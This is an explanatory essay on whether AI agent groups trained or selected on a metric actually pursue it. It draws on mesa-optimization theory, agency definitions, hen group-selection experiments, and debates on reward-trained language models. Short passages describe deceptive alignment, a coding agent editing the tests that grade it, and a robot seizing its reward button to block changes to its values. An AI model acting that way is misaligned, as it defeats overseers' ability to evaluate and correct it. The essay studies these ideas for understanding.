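# Does a trained group of AI agents pursue the metric it was selected on?

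## What a system was selected for and what it tries to do

AI developers often have several agents work as a group. An agent here is a program that takes in observations or messages and responds with actions or messages; many current agents run on a large language model. One agent may write code while another tests it, or one may split a job into parts and assign them to the others. People can design such a group by hand, but they increasingly leave part of the design to an automatic procedure that tries many versions of the group, scores each one, and keeps or strengthens whatever scores well.

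The procedure can take different forms. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network so that actions that earned reward become more likely. An evolutionary search copies the better candidates with small random changes and discards the rest. In other searches, a language model writes and revises a *workflow*, a program that determines which language-model calls to make, in what order, and how to combine their outputs.

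The same four terms apply to all of these cases. The *outer process* is the training or search that produces a system by keeping what scores well. The *metric* is the score, reward or fitness that the outer process uses to choose among candidates. The *artifact* is what the outer process produces: weights, prompts, code, or a whole group of agents. *Run time* is the period when the artifact acts, after the outer process has finished shaping it.

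Selecting a group for X shows, by itself, only that the group scored well on X under the conditions in which the selection process measured it. Many people infer, without noticing, that the group also optimizes X. That inference moves from a claim about the selection process to a claim about what the group does at run time. It holds only if the group optimizes something and that something is X, and either condition can fail.

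The difference hardly shows until those conditions change. Suppose an outer process has selected a group of warehouse robots for the number of parcels they move per hour, and a shelf then blocks the main aisle. Robots that pursue throughput will look for another route. They may also find ways of raising the count that the owner would not want, such as carrying the same parcel back and forth. Robots that only have driving habits that used to yield high throughput will do neither, and will probably queue in front of the shelf. An owner who assumes that this second kind of robot pursues throughput because it was selected for it will expect too much competence and guard against the wrong failures.

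### Bottle caps and optimizers

Much of the current vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A system's purpose is the job an outer process shaped it to do, while its goal is whatever it pursues through its own optimization. A system can have a purpose without having a goal. Under the paper's fairly demanding definition, an optimizer must search internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective, and it must contain an explicit representation of that objective.

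A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and was shaped to do so, but it is not an optimizer, because it does no searching itself. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible shapes until one worked. Daniel Filan gives this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* and credits Abram Demski with at least half of it. Filan holds that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so good results alone do not show that it is one.

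Sometimes, though, the outer process finds an artifact that does search. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the *base optimizer* and the searching artifact a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". A mesa-optimizer is also called an *inner optimizer*. The *base objective* is the metric, the criterion by which the base optimizer chooses among artifacts. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion by which the inner optimizer chooses among its own outputs. No programmer writes the mesa-objective; it is whatever objective the outer process happened to find that led to good scores in training.

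They add a third term, the *behavioural objective*, for the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Formally, it is what would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Every object has a behavioural objective, even a brick, whose behaviour perfectly fits the objective of doing what that brick does. So being able to describe a group as maximizing something is very weak evidence that it maximizes anything. People who say that a trained group "optimizes" its metric have often shown only that the metric is its behavioural objective under training conditions.

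An agent's objective can differ from the one it was selected on. Suppose an outer process trains an agent to reach doors, and in every training maze the doors are red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same score, so no amount of training in those mazes can favour one objective over the other. If the agent is later placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may walk to a blue door, or it may skilfully find its way to a red object. Redness here is a *proxy*, something that went along with the metric during training but may not do so later.

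After training ends, the metric no longer directly affects what the system does. The system's outputs depend on its internal workings and its inputs, so the metric can influence them only through what training left in the system or through information about the metric in the inputs. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has made a related argument against assuming that an agent trained on reward must want reward.

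When should one expect an outer process to leave an inner optimizer behind, and when only a bundle of habits? Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of possibilities. Suppose the artifact will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The outer process has P bits to spend. Building an artifact that can do x bits of searching at run time costs f(x) of them, and the remainder gets spread over the N situations. Each situation then receives

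(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the outer process favours the x that makes this largest. Take some invented numbers: P is 100 and f(x) is 10x. With two kinds of situation, an artifact that does no searching gets 50 bits in each, while one with x = 10 gets only 10, so habits win easily. With fifty kinds of situation the habits get 2 bits each and the searcher still gets 10. Varied surroundings therefore favour search at run time and narrow ones favour habits. The authors themselves call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it leaves open whether gradient training can actually reach the better artifact. It does suggest that the answer will differ from one trained group to the next.

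### Where the optimizing can sit in a group

Hubinger and colleagues mostly have a single neural network in mind. In a group, optimization can happen in more places. The outer process that trains the group optimizes by definition. A single member may optimize at run time, for instance by comparing delivery routes to plan one. The group as a whole may also carry out a search even if no member does. Suppose one agent lists possible docks for a parcel, a second assigns a number to whatever it receives, and a third keeps the item with the higher number. The second agent never chooses a dock and the third has no information about what the numbers measure, so the search and its objective exist only in how the agents interact.

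These possibilities are independent. A group may contain a route planner that searches hard for short routes while the group as a whole follows a fixed division of labour that does not change at run time. So finding an optimizer among the members does not establish that the group is one, still less that the group optimizes the metric on which the outer process selected it. Hubinger and colleagues come close to this point when they discuss a proposed picture of AI development in which services build further services in a chain. They note that the inner optimizer might be the last service or one somewhere in the middle.

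### A team of two

A small example makes the difference exact. A depot receives 100 parcels, 50 fragile and 50 sturdy. Fragile parcels belong at dock 1 and sturdy ones at dock 2, and the metric is the number of parcels taken to the correct dock. The system has two agents. The *sorter* sees only the label, which is red or blank, and sends a message, 0 or 1. The *carrier* sees only the message and takes the parcel to dock 1 or dock 2. During training, every fragile parcel has a red label and every sturdy parcel has a blank one.

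The sorter has four possible rules: always send 0, always send 1, send 1 for red and 0 for blank, or the reverse. The carrier also has four, so there are 16 possible teams. In 12 of them, at least one member ignores its input, so every parcel goes to the same dock and the score is 50. Two teams score 100. In one, 1 means red and the carrier takes 1 to dock 1; in the other, 0 means red and the carrier takes 0 to dock 1. The remaining two teams pair the sorter from one perfect team with the carrier from the other, and they score 0. No rule in a perfect team is therefore good by itself, and selection on the metric favored a match between two rules.

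The simplest outer process tries all 16 teams and keeps one that scores 100. Only two teams do, so the search halves the candidates three times, which is three bits of optimization in the units above. The result, called the lookup team here, is a pair of lookup tables with two entries each. The tables contain nothing about fragility or scores, and they compare no options. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which stores a separate output for every input, can never be a mesa-optimizer, and the lookup team plainly contains no inner optimizer.

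If we freeze the lookup team and then remove the labels from 20 of the fragile parcels, it sends those parcels to dock 2 and its score drops from 100 to 80. If we restore the labels but change the metric so that fragile parcels belong at dock 2 and sturdy ones at dock 1, the team sorts as it did before and scores 0. Rerunning the search under the new metric, however, produces a team that scores 100.

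(A rerun would not have helped with the missing labels. A sorter that sees only labels cannot distinguish a blank fragile parcel from a sturdy one, so 80 is the best that any of the 16 teams can do. Part of a bad score may simply reflect what the artifact is able to perceive.)

Two better-equipped teams serve as a comparison. In both, the sorter can open parcels to inspect the contents and has a plan of the conveyor belts. For each message it could send, it works out where the parcel would end up, then chooses a message whose result satisfies a rule about which parcels belong where. The carrier is still a lookup table, so only the sorter optimizes. In the *stored-rule team*, the sorter uses its own copy of the rule from training, while in the *current-rule team* it reads the rule from a notice that the depot keeps up to date.

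Both teams score 100 when 20 labels are missing, because neither relied on labels. When the docks are swapped in the metric, the stored-rule team keeps sending fragile parcels to dock 1 and scores 0, while the current-rule team reads the new notice and scores 100.

A sorter that recognises parcels correctly and follows a fixed table, sending 1 for fragile and 0 for sturdy, would also score 100 and then 0, like the stored-rule team, but without weighing any options. The two can be distinguished by crossing the belts, so that parcels sent towards dock 1 arrive at dock 2 and vice versa, and correcting the plan to match. The sorter with the fixed table then scores 0, while the stored-rule team works out the new consequences, reverses its messages and scores 100.

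| Team | As in training | 20 labels missing | Docks swapped in the metric | Belts crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup team, frozen | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup team, search rerun after each change | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Stored-rule team, frozen | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Current-rule team, frozen | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All of these teams have a perfect training score, and an outer process with the same metric could have produced any of them, but they represent three grades of pursuit. The lookup team has only *selected heuristics*, which are rules of behaviour that survived because they scored well and that run without reference to any score. The stored-rule team shows *pursuit of a stored objective*. It weighs options at run time by an internal objective that matched the metric in training but has no further link to it. The current-rule team shows *metric pursuit*. It steers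 by the metric itself, or by a belief about it, so its behaviour changes when the metric or the belief does.

The clause about belief matters because a group can pursue its metric while misinformed. If someone posts a false notice that the docks have been swapped, the current-rule team will score 0 even though it is still pursuing the metric. A group's score, whether low or high, therefore does not prove whether it pursues its metric.

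Hubinger and colleagues make much the same distinction as the one between the stored rule and the notice. Information about the base objective can enter an artifact through training, which builds it in, or through the artifact's own inputs, in which case the artifact models the objective. They call an inner optimizer whose goal points to such a model *corrigibly aligned*. They also describe a more worrying case, *deceptive alignment*, in which an inner optimizer has some other objective, understands the base objective, and scores well for the time being so that training will not change it. A deceptively aligned current-rule team would produce the same row of hundreds. The tests in the table can therefore show that behaviour follows the metric, but not whether the metric is the team's final aim or a means to something else.

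Filan argues against defining an optimizer, without regard to its inner workings, as any system whose goal does better with the system than without it. One version of this definition compares the system with a randomly scrambled version of itself. The average score over all 16 teams is 50, so the lookup team beats its scrambled version by 50 points and would count as an optimizer, as would a bottle cap. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility to show that the definition can also exclude systems that do optimize. In the depot, such a case could involve a supervisor who would take over and sort every parcel correctly if the current-rule team disappeared. The team would then make no difference to the score, even though it still steers by the rule on the notice.

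### Agents as systems that would adapt

The test with the crossed belts resembles the formal definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It contrasts a firm, which sets its price to make a profit and would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

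Kenton and colleagues give a procedure to go with the definition. They draw a causal graph and give each variable a *mechanism*, which fixes how that variable depends on its causes. Then they intervene on the mechanisms and see which others respond. In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares. It lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, choosing right gets it with probability only 0.3, and a mouse that knows of the change will go left. The mouse counts as an agent because its decision rule responds to a change in the mechanism that places the cheese.

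The next step is to distinguish ends from means. The mouse's rule also responds to ice, because ice affects where the mouse lands. But the mouse would stop responding to ice if its own position no longer affected whether it found cheese, so position is a means to the end of finding cheese.

The same check identifies different goals for the two teams that inspect parcels. The stored-rule team responds to the belts, and would do so even if the depot stopped keeping score, because it consults its own copy of the rule. It ignores changes in the metric, so the check would identify its goal as where the parcels end up. The current-rule team responds to the belts only as long as the parcels' places affect the score. It also responds to changes in the metric, so the check identifies the metric itself as its goal.

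Once frozen, the lookup team does not respond to crossed belts or to a new metric, so by this definition it is no more an agent than the rock is. If the search counts as part of the system and runs again after each change, the search and its team together adapt to both changes, scoring 100 each time, and so together they are an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in two familiar cases. A finished thermostat will not adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count a reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, while the learned policy, once frozen, generally is not one.

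When a group of agents is selected on a metric, the outer selection process usually does optimize that metric, either alone or together with the latest group it produced. The word "system" can refer to this whole selection setup or to the deployed group. "This system optimizes the metric" may be true of the setup, but a listener will naturally hear it as a claim about the group. This ambiguity helps explain the faulty inference from how a group was selected to what it pursues.

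Kenton and colleagues take the wide reading seriously. They write that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. In a LessWrong comment on *Discovering Agents*, the post announcing the paper, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find "a system with its creation process" an odd candidate. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different had humans evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency as the thermostat does. He or she also suggested a separate notion of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify, since they adapt to a new environment without evolving again. This narrower notion is the useful one for questions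 about run time.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out a machine's history and considers only whether the machine as it stands can be consistently interpreted as solving a decision problem under incomplete information. Such an interpretation can attribute too much to a machine, since even one with no outputs can be interpreted as having internal states that influence the world.

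*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by some of the same researchers (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), makes the choice less sharp by treating adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. Similarly, rerunning the search is slow adaptation and reading a notice is fast adaptation. The post places language models at the fast end, because a prompt can teach a model something new while its weights stay fixed. This is an important qualification to the verdict on frozen policies, since behaviour can change even when the weights don't. A group of language-model agents that can read its scoring rule at run time is at least able to act like the current-rule team.

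Strictly speaking, the current-rule team is also a lookup table, only a larger one with a column for the notice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any policy can be called adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour one counts. They argue that where a system's boundary lies and whether it has a goal worth mentioning also depend on such choices. Kenton and colleagues similarly acknowledge that what their procedure labels a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller put in the graph. The rows of the table are still not interchangeable, because once someone has fixed the frame (this group, frozen, with these inputs), whether the group's behaviour changes when the notice does is a matter of fact. One must therefore state the frame before asking what a group pursues.

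In a group, it can be hard to tell how many agents there are. Kenton and colleagues show that a common reinforcement learning design, in which a *critic* predicts rewards and an *actor* follows its advice, appears as two agents in a detailed graph and as one in a coarser graph, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. However, their procedure for identifying agents also merges two separate agents into one when they share a single goal, which they list as a limitation. Training on a team score tends to produce agents with a shared goal. If a sorter and a carrier each pursued the depot's metric, the procedure would identify one agent with two decisions, just as it would if a single agent controlled both.

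The choice of frame depends on what one wants to predict. Predicting what a group will do next week, with no retraining in between, requires the narrow frame. The history of selection then explains how the group got its rules but doesn't predict how it will respond to a new one. If the developers keep retraining the group while it works, the outer process also responds to change, and the wide frame may predict better over months. Even then, what happens at the depot between updates depends on what the frozen team does.

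## Hens selected by the output of their cage

The depot example is invented, but animal breeders have run an outer process on real groups. In 1982 William Muir of Purdue University began one on White Leghorn hens, a laying breed that farms often keep several to a cage. Caged hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and many farms trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir wanted to breed hens that would do well in shared cages.

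In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each sire family (birds with the same father) together in one cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's performance. A hen that laid well in a poorly performing cage was therefore rejected with the rest of her family. He also kept an unselected control line with about as many breeding birds, but housed those hens one to a cage. The selected line changed as follows between its second and sixth generations.

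| Selected line, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, a hen living 348 days would lay about 181 eggs, which accounts for 90 of the 146 eggs gained. Muir was most surprised by the speed of the improvement, because most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

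In the control line 9.1% of hens died, so by the sixth generation the selected hens in shared cages were dying no faster than unselected hens housed alone. The control doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages, and some of the drop in mortality may reflect differences between years. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) partly addresses this limitation, reporting that at 58 weeks of age the selected line had significantly lower mortality than both a control group and a commercial line. However, the selected line's mortality in communal cages was 20%, more than double Muir's figure for the sixth generation.

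### What changed in the birds

In a companion paper with the same main title, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of hens after seven generations of selection with that of the control stock they came from and a commercial strain. They used 48 twelve-hen cages of each, and all the birds had intact beaks. In these cages the selected hens had fewer hostile encounters than the control hens, and the commercial hens had the most.

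The selected hens showed restraint in crowded cages, where selection had acted on how families did, but this did not extend to a generally gentle temperament. Selected and control hens usually did not differ in fearfulness or in how they reacted to frustration. When Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens fought no less than the controls, and the selected males were more aggressive than control males and tended to dominate them. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the breeding programme that the males aimed to keep the peace.

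Breeders explain results like Muir's by separating two kinds of genetic effect. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, a review, distinguishes direct effects, which an animal's genes have on its own performance, from associative effects, which they have on other animals. As an invented example, suppose a placid hen lays 200 eggs a year if nobody pecks her, and a bully lays 210 but reduces the output of each of her eight cage mates by 5. In a cage with one bully, she lays 210 and the others lay 195 each. A breeder who ranks hens by their own eggs will choose the bully, whether the hens are tested in that cage or alone. But a cage of nine bullies lays only 170 eggs per hen, compared with 200 in a cage of nine placid hens.

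In symbols, if d is what a hen would lay undisturbed and s is her effect on each of the other n − 1 hens, she adds

d + (n − 1)s

to the cage's total. For a placid hen that is 200, and for a bully it is 210 − 8 × 5 = 170. Muir's score included the second term, so his selection could favour genes for leaving other hens alone.

The cage's output could rise without any hen representing it. Each hen only had to attack her neighbours less often, and they then lived to lay more eggs. The cage didn't need to represent its output either, because nothing in it had to compare ways of getting more eggs. A hen may well pursue some things, such as food, but the experiment gives no reason to think she pursues cage output. If Muir had reversed his rule and bred from the worst cages, the hens already in the cages would have had no reason to behave differently. Only later generations would have changed, just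 as the depot's lookup team changes only when someone reruns the search. The hens' restraint is a selected heuristic, one of the three grades of pursuit.

An experiment with flour beetles illustrates the same point more starkly. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how Michael Wade selected some groups of beetles for larger populations and others for smaller ones. Group selection worked in both directions, even though he had formed the groups at random, but selecting individuals did not work. Few people would conclude that the beetles selected for smaller populations were trying to keep their numbers low.

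### Fleet deer and fleet herds

Biologists have long argued over when a group's good performance counts as an adaptation of the group. George Williams drew the best-known distinction in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), where he contrasted a herd of fleet deer with a fleet herd of deer (recounted in Okasha and Paternotte, 2012, *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*). If predators catch the slower deer, deer evolve to be fast, which makes the herd fast too. The herd may benefit, but speed spread because it helped individual deer. Williams called such a gain a fortuitous group benefit and reserved the term *group adaptation* for features that evolved because they benefited the group.

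The hens' restraint passes Williams's test, because Muir's rule favoured it for its effect on the cage. Their higher laying rate is harder to classify, because some of the increase may come from individual hens being better layers. The test only concerns why a feature spread, so a herd whose speed passes it need not be trying to be fast.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides similarly argued that individual organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. For example, a broody hen will sit on a china egg. Sitting on egg-shaped objects produced chicks in the past, and hens still do it when no chicks will follow. A hen that maximized her number of descendants would abandon the china egg once she could tell it was fake. If natural selection has left even individual animals with such habits, selection on a group's score is weak evidence that the group pursues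 that score.

### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Some biologists describe certain groups, such as honeybee colonies, as *superorganisms* that act as if to maximize their own reproduction. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), worked out when the mathematics of selection justifies this description. They found it fully justified if a group's members are genetically identical, partly justified if the members differ but none can expect to out-reproduce the others, and unjustified otherwise.

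Their argument starts with gene frequencies. Let w_ij be the expected reproductive success of member j of group i, scaled so that the population average is 1. Let p_ij be a score for that member's genes, for example how many copies of a certain gene it carries, and let w_i and p_i be the averages for the group. An equation due to George Price then gives the expected change in the average gene score over one generation:

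E(Δp) = cov(w_i, p_i) + average over groups of cov(w_ij, p_ij)

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them. If eggs stood for offspring in the invented cages, a gene for bullying would have a negative first term, because cages with many bullies lay fewer eggs, and a positive second term, because bullies lay more eggs than their cage mates. Both of Gardner and Grafen's conditions set the second term to zero. Muir's rule came close to doing so, since a hen could gain little by pecking a cage mate when he kept or rejected the whole family.

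The other half of the argument defines optimizing. Gardner and Grafen borrow from economics the idea of an optimization program, which consists of a strategy, a set of possible strategies and a function that rates them. They treat the group as the agent, its traits π as its strategy, and its expected reproductive success W(π) as the rating:

maximize W(π) over all π in P,

where P is the set of traits a group could have. They stress that this states a problem without implying that any group has solved it. A group is optimal if no other π in P has a higher W. To connect the program with selection, they look for six links:

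1. If every group is optimal, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
2. If every group is optimal, no rare new variant is favoured.
3. If all groups fall equally short of the optimum, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
4. If all groups fall equally short, selection would favour at least one new variant.
5. If groups differ in W, the expected change in each gene equals its covariance with the groups' relative W.
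6. If no gene is expected to change and no new variant is favoured, every group is optimal.

All six hold for identical members. When members differ but competition is fully repressed, the fourth and sixth fail, because a better group may need several different genes to come together in one place, which nothing guarantees. The same problem arose in the depot, where a sorter's rule was good only alongside the matching carrier's rule. When members can compete, Gardner and Grafen can prove none of the six, because a gene may spread within groups while it lowers W.

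An animal's body comes close to the first condition, since its cells descend from a single cell. Honeybee colonies come close to the second, because workers police one another's reproduction. Gardner and Grafen accept that no real species has exactly zero selection within groups. They think the superorganism view is still useful where such selection is negligible, but they say it is not negligible in most species. They also argue that policing cannot itself be a group adaptation, because it has to be in place before the group can evolve as a unit. With the hens, the breeder limited selection within groups, as policing does in a hive.

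The model leaves out classes such as male and female or young and adult, which is an awkward omission because insect colonies are the standard examples. Twyman and Gardner (2025) address this problem in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*.

The result doesn't require any search inside the group. In the basic model, genes fix each group's traits. Gardner and Grafen exclude flexible behaviour for simplicity, although they say it would be easy to add. Every "maximizing agent" in the model is therefore closer to the depot's lookup team than to a team that weighs options. Selection improves the groups over generations, and describing a group as an agent is a way to describe the direction of that improvement. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, accordingly defines group adaptation as the appearance of design at the group level. Gardner (2019) defends talk of agents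 as an aid to understanding and to making testable predictions, and denies that it commits biologists to the view that any trait is optimal.

### Links that hold for the wrong reason

Okasha and Paternotte accept this way of defining adaptation but dispute which groups satisfy it. They point out that "no gene is expected to change" is ambiguous, because it can cover only the genes now present in the population or also any variant that might have been there. On the wider reading, a group doesn't meet the condition just because its members are identical. If one member of a clonal group can expect more offspring because the others help her, a hypothetical gene that only she carried would spread, so the first and third links fail. Groups in which competition is repressed do satisfy the wider reading.

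The ranking reverses on the narrower reading. Suppose groups of four are AAAA, BBBB or AABB, and the mixed groups do best while the two pure types do equally well. The groups differ in success, yet neither A nor B gains, so the fifth link fails even though competition within groups is fully repressed. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the readings. But they question the failure Gardner and Grafen found in the fourth link, because a better individual may also need several mutations at once, and the theory of individual adaptation assumes that these can occur.

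Their other criticism brings back Williams's deer. Take clonal groups of aphids that have no social behaviour. All the links can hold for them, but only because each aphid does well or badly on its own, and Williams would call any advantage to the group fortuitous. To separate the two cases, Okasha and Paternotte use a regression known as contextual analysis:

w_ij = β₁p_ij + β₂p_i + error

β₁ measures how an individual's own genes affect its success, and β₂ measures the effect of the group's genetic make-up. When all members of each group are genetically identical, p_ij always equals p_i and the data can't separate the two effects. Okasha and Paternotte therefore ask what would happen if the groups became genetically mixed. If an individual's own genes then affected its success directly, the links had held for the wrong reason. Otherwise, something about the group, such as a mechanism that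 represses competition, had been responsible for them.

Gardner and Grafen had already objected in 2009 that contextual analysis can report group selection even when all groups are equally successful. They had also distinguished group adaptations from traits that only happen to help a group, but their own criterion still counts the aphids as a case of group adaptation. Their objection to contextual analysis does not defend that criterion against Okasha and Paternotte, who show that Price's equation can express the extra condition just as well. Okasha and Paternotte's criticism therefore stands for anyone who uses "group adaptation" in Williams's sense. Even their stricter condition requires only the right causal history and organization, and a group could meet it without comparing any options.

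Like the members of the theorem's groups, copies of one AI model that share a single training score are identical, and none can gain at another's expense. The theorem's genetics do not apply to them. Its restriction to fixed traits does not apply either, because copies can receive different instructions and may be able to read about their score while they work.

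## Language models trained on reward

Most agents in current groups run on a language model that its developers already trained on reward, and every group built from that model inherits any tendencies it learned in training. If the model learned to desire reward, a group could pursue a score even though nobody selected the group itself on one.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that training on reward will not, in general, produce agents that mainly want reward. He defined a *reward optimizer* by its choices, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. For example, if a cleaning robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal and a dirty floor over a clean floor and no signal. Turner's definition is looser than Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an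 optimizer, because an agent could meet Turner's without searching or representing reward internally.

### Where reward enters an update

Turner's argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, adjusts the weights like this once the model has acted and a reward has followed:

θ ← θ + α R ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the situation, and a is the action the model took. The model gave that action probability πθ(a | s), and the gradient ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. α is a small step size, and R is the reward that followed. When a language model writes an answer, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and in the simplest version all the tokens in an answer share the same R.

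Reward affects the update only by multiplying the gradient. For example, a model with a single weight θ might choose between two actions, taking the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, each action has a probability of 50%. If the model takes the first, the gradient of that action's log-probability is 0.5. With a learning rate α of 1, a reward of 1 moves θ to 0.5 and raises the first action's probability to 62%. A reward of 3 raises it to 82%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The model never receives the reward R as an input, and the reward it would have earned for the second action doesn't affect the update.

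Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of something an agent enjoys and wants. When a robot bins some rubbish and reward follows, the update makes it more likely to reach for rubbish the next time it sees some. If the robot was computing where the rubbish lay and how to grasp it, training will tend to strengthen those computations. Training can also strengthen thoughts about reward, but only if the robot was having them. Similarly, a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may become more of a reward-seeker, while someone who was thinking about friends and the way to the restaurant probably won't.

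In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's account of this mechanism. He had originally claimed that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, which is not true in general. The gradient changes whichever weights would make the action more probable, and those may not be the weights that produced it. He revised this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He still thinks networks change most easily in ways that build on reasoning they already have, so an agent that runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears.

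### What else gets selected

Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argues that this does not favour agents that want reward over agents that want something that always accompanies it. As with the doors and red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin earns as much reward as one that wants reward. Turner adds that if selecting for reward produced agents that want it, evolution's selection for reproductive success should have produced animals that pursue reproductive success, and it did not.

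This answer shows that selection for reward doesn't imply a desire for reward, but it doesn't make reward optimizers unlikely. Turner still needs a reason to expect other motives instead, and he relies on the order in which an agent learns. He expects the robot to develop drives about rubbish before any about reward. Once it understands the reward button, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning, so a robot that cares about rubbish would leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the robot might still seize control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, though Pope counts that as seeking power, not reward. If an agent presses the button by accident early in training, the reward will reinforce the habit, so Turner advises developers to keep the button out of reach until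 the agent can predict the consequences. He expects capable agents to have some desire for reward, but as a secondary motive.

Convergence theorems seem to threaten this argument. They give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach a policy that earns the most reward possible. Turner's example is *value iteration*, which keeps a table of how much future reward each situation is worth and repeatedly updates every entry from its neighbours:

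V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that action a leads to, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent earns 1 per step at home, but a drug ten steps away would give it a one-time reward of 100. Staying at home forever is worth 10, while going to the drug is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35. After enough rounds, the drug's discounted value reaches the entry for home, and the agent sets off for the drug. If the world contains a reward button, the same procedure sends the agent there.

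Turner replies that these guarantees depend on exploration that real agents cannot do. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and one that never tries the drug gets no update from it. His reply is good for remote or dangerous actions but weaker where a model can easily stumble on a way to exploit its score, as a coding agent can when it is allowed to edit the tests that grade it.

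In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which do not plan using a model of the environment. Besides REINFORCE, these include PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Turner had already written in the original text that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

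### A frozen network that follows the reward

The pseudonymous writer gwern objects that the claim fails even within this scope, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that tracks reward by itself. In gwern's example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only one gives a reward. A simple network without inputs learns through REINFORCE to choose the left lever. If the trainer freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. The trainer then uses the same algorithm on a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, and shows it the rewards it has received so far. With its weights also frozen, this network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap and then switches to the other one.

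The simple network behaves like the depot's lookup team, while the recurrent one behaves more like the current-rule team, with its record of rewards in place of the notice. Whether the artifact pursues its metric therefore depends at least as much on what it can observe and how much the metric varied during training as on the training algorithm.

Gwern also points out that an engineer could replace the trained recurrent network with a short fixed rule, roughly "repeat the last choice unless recent rewards have stopped". This rule follows reward from one lever to the other without predicting or comparing anything. But it would ignore a sign showing which lever now gives rewards, while a recurrent network could learn to use such signs if training included them. A system can therefore pursue a metric through one kind of change but not others, so a claim that it pursues reward should specify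 which changes it responds to.

According to gwern, language models optimize reward, and this is why they game their tests. The levers can't establish this, because they show only that a policy-gradient method can produce a policy that tracks reward. Gwern accepts that the outcome depends on the environment, the data, the computing power and other details of the system, so whether it happened in a particular language model is an empirical question.

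Other systems use reward at run time by design. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The system as a whole searches for a high score even if the language model inside it doesn't aim for one, just as three agents could together choose a dock that none of them was choosing individually. Turner's argument also doesn't cover agents that plan by comparing predicted future reward. One commenter with a background in neuroscience argues that the better such an agent predicts, the closer its choices will come to maximizing reward, and that humans do the same thing badly. Another commenter replied that some very rational people still put what they care about above reward.

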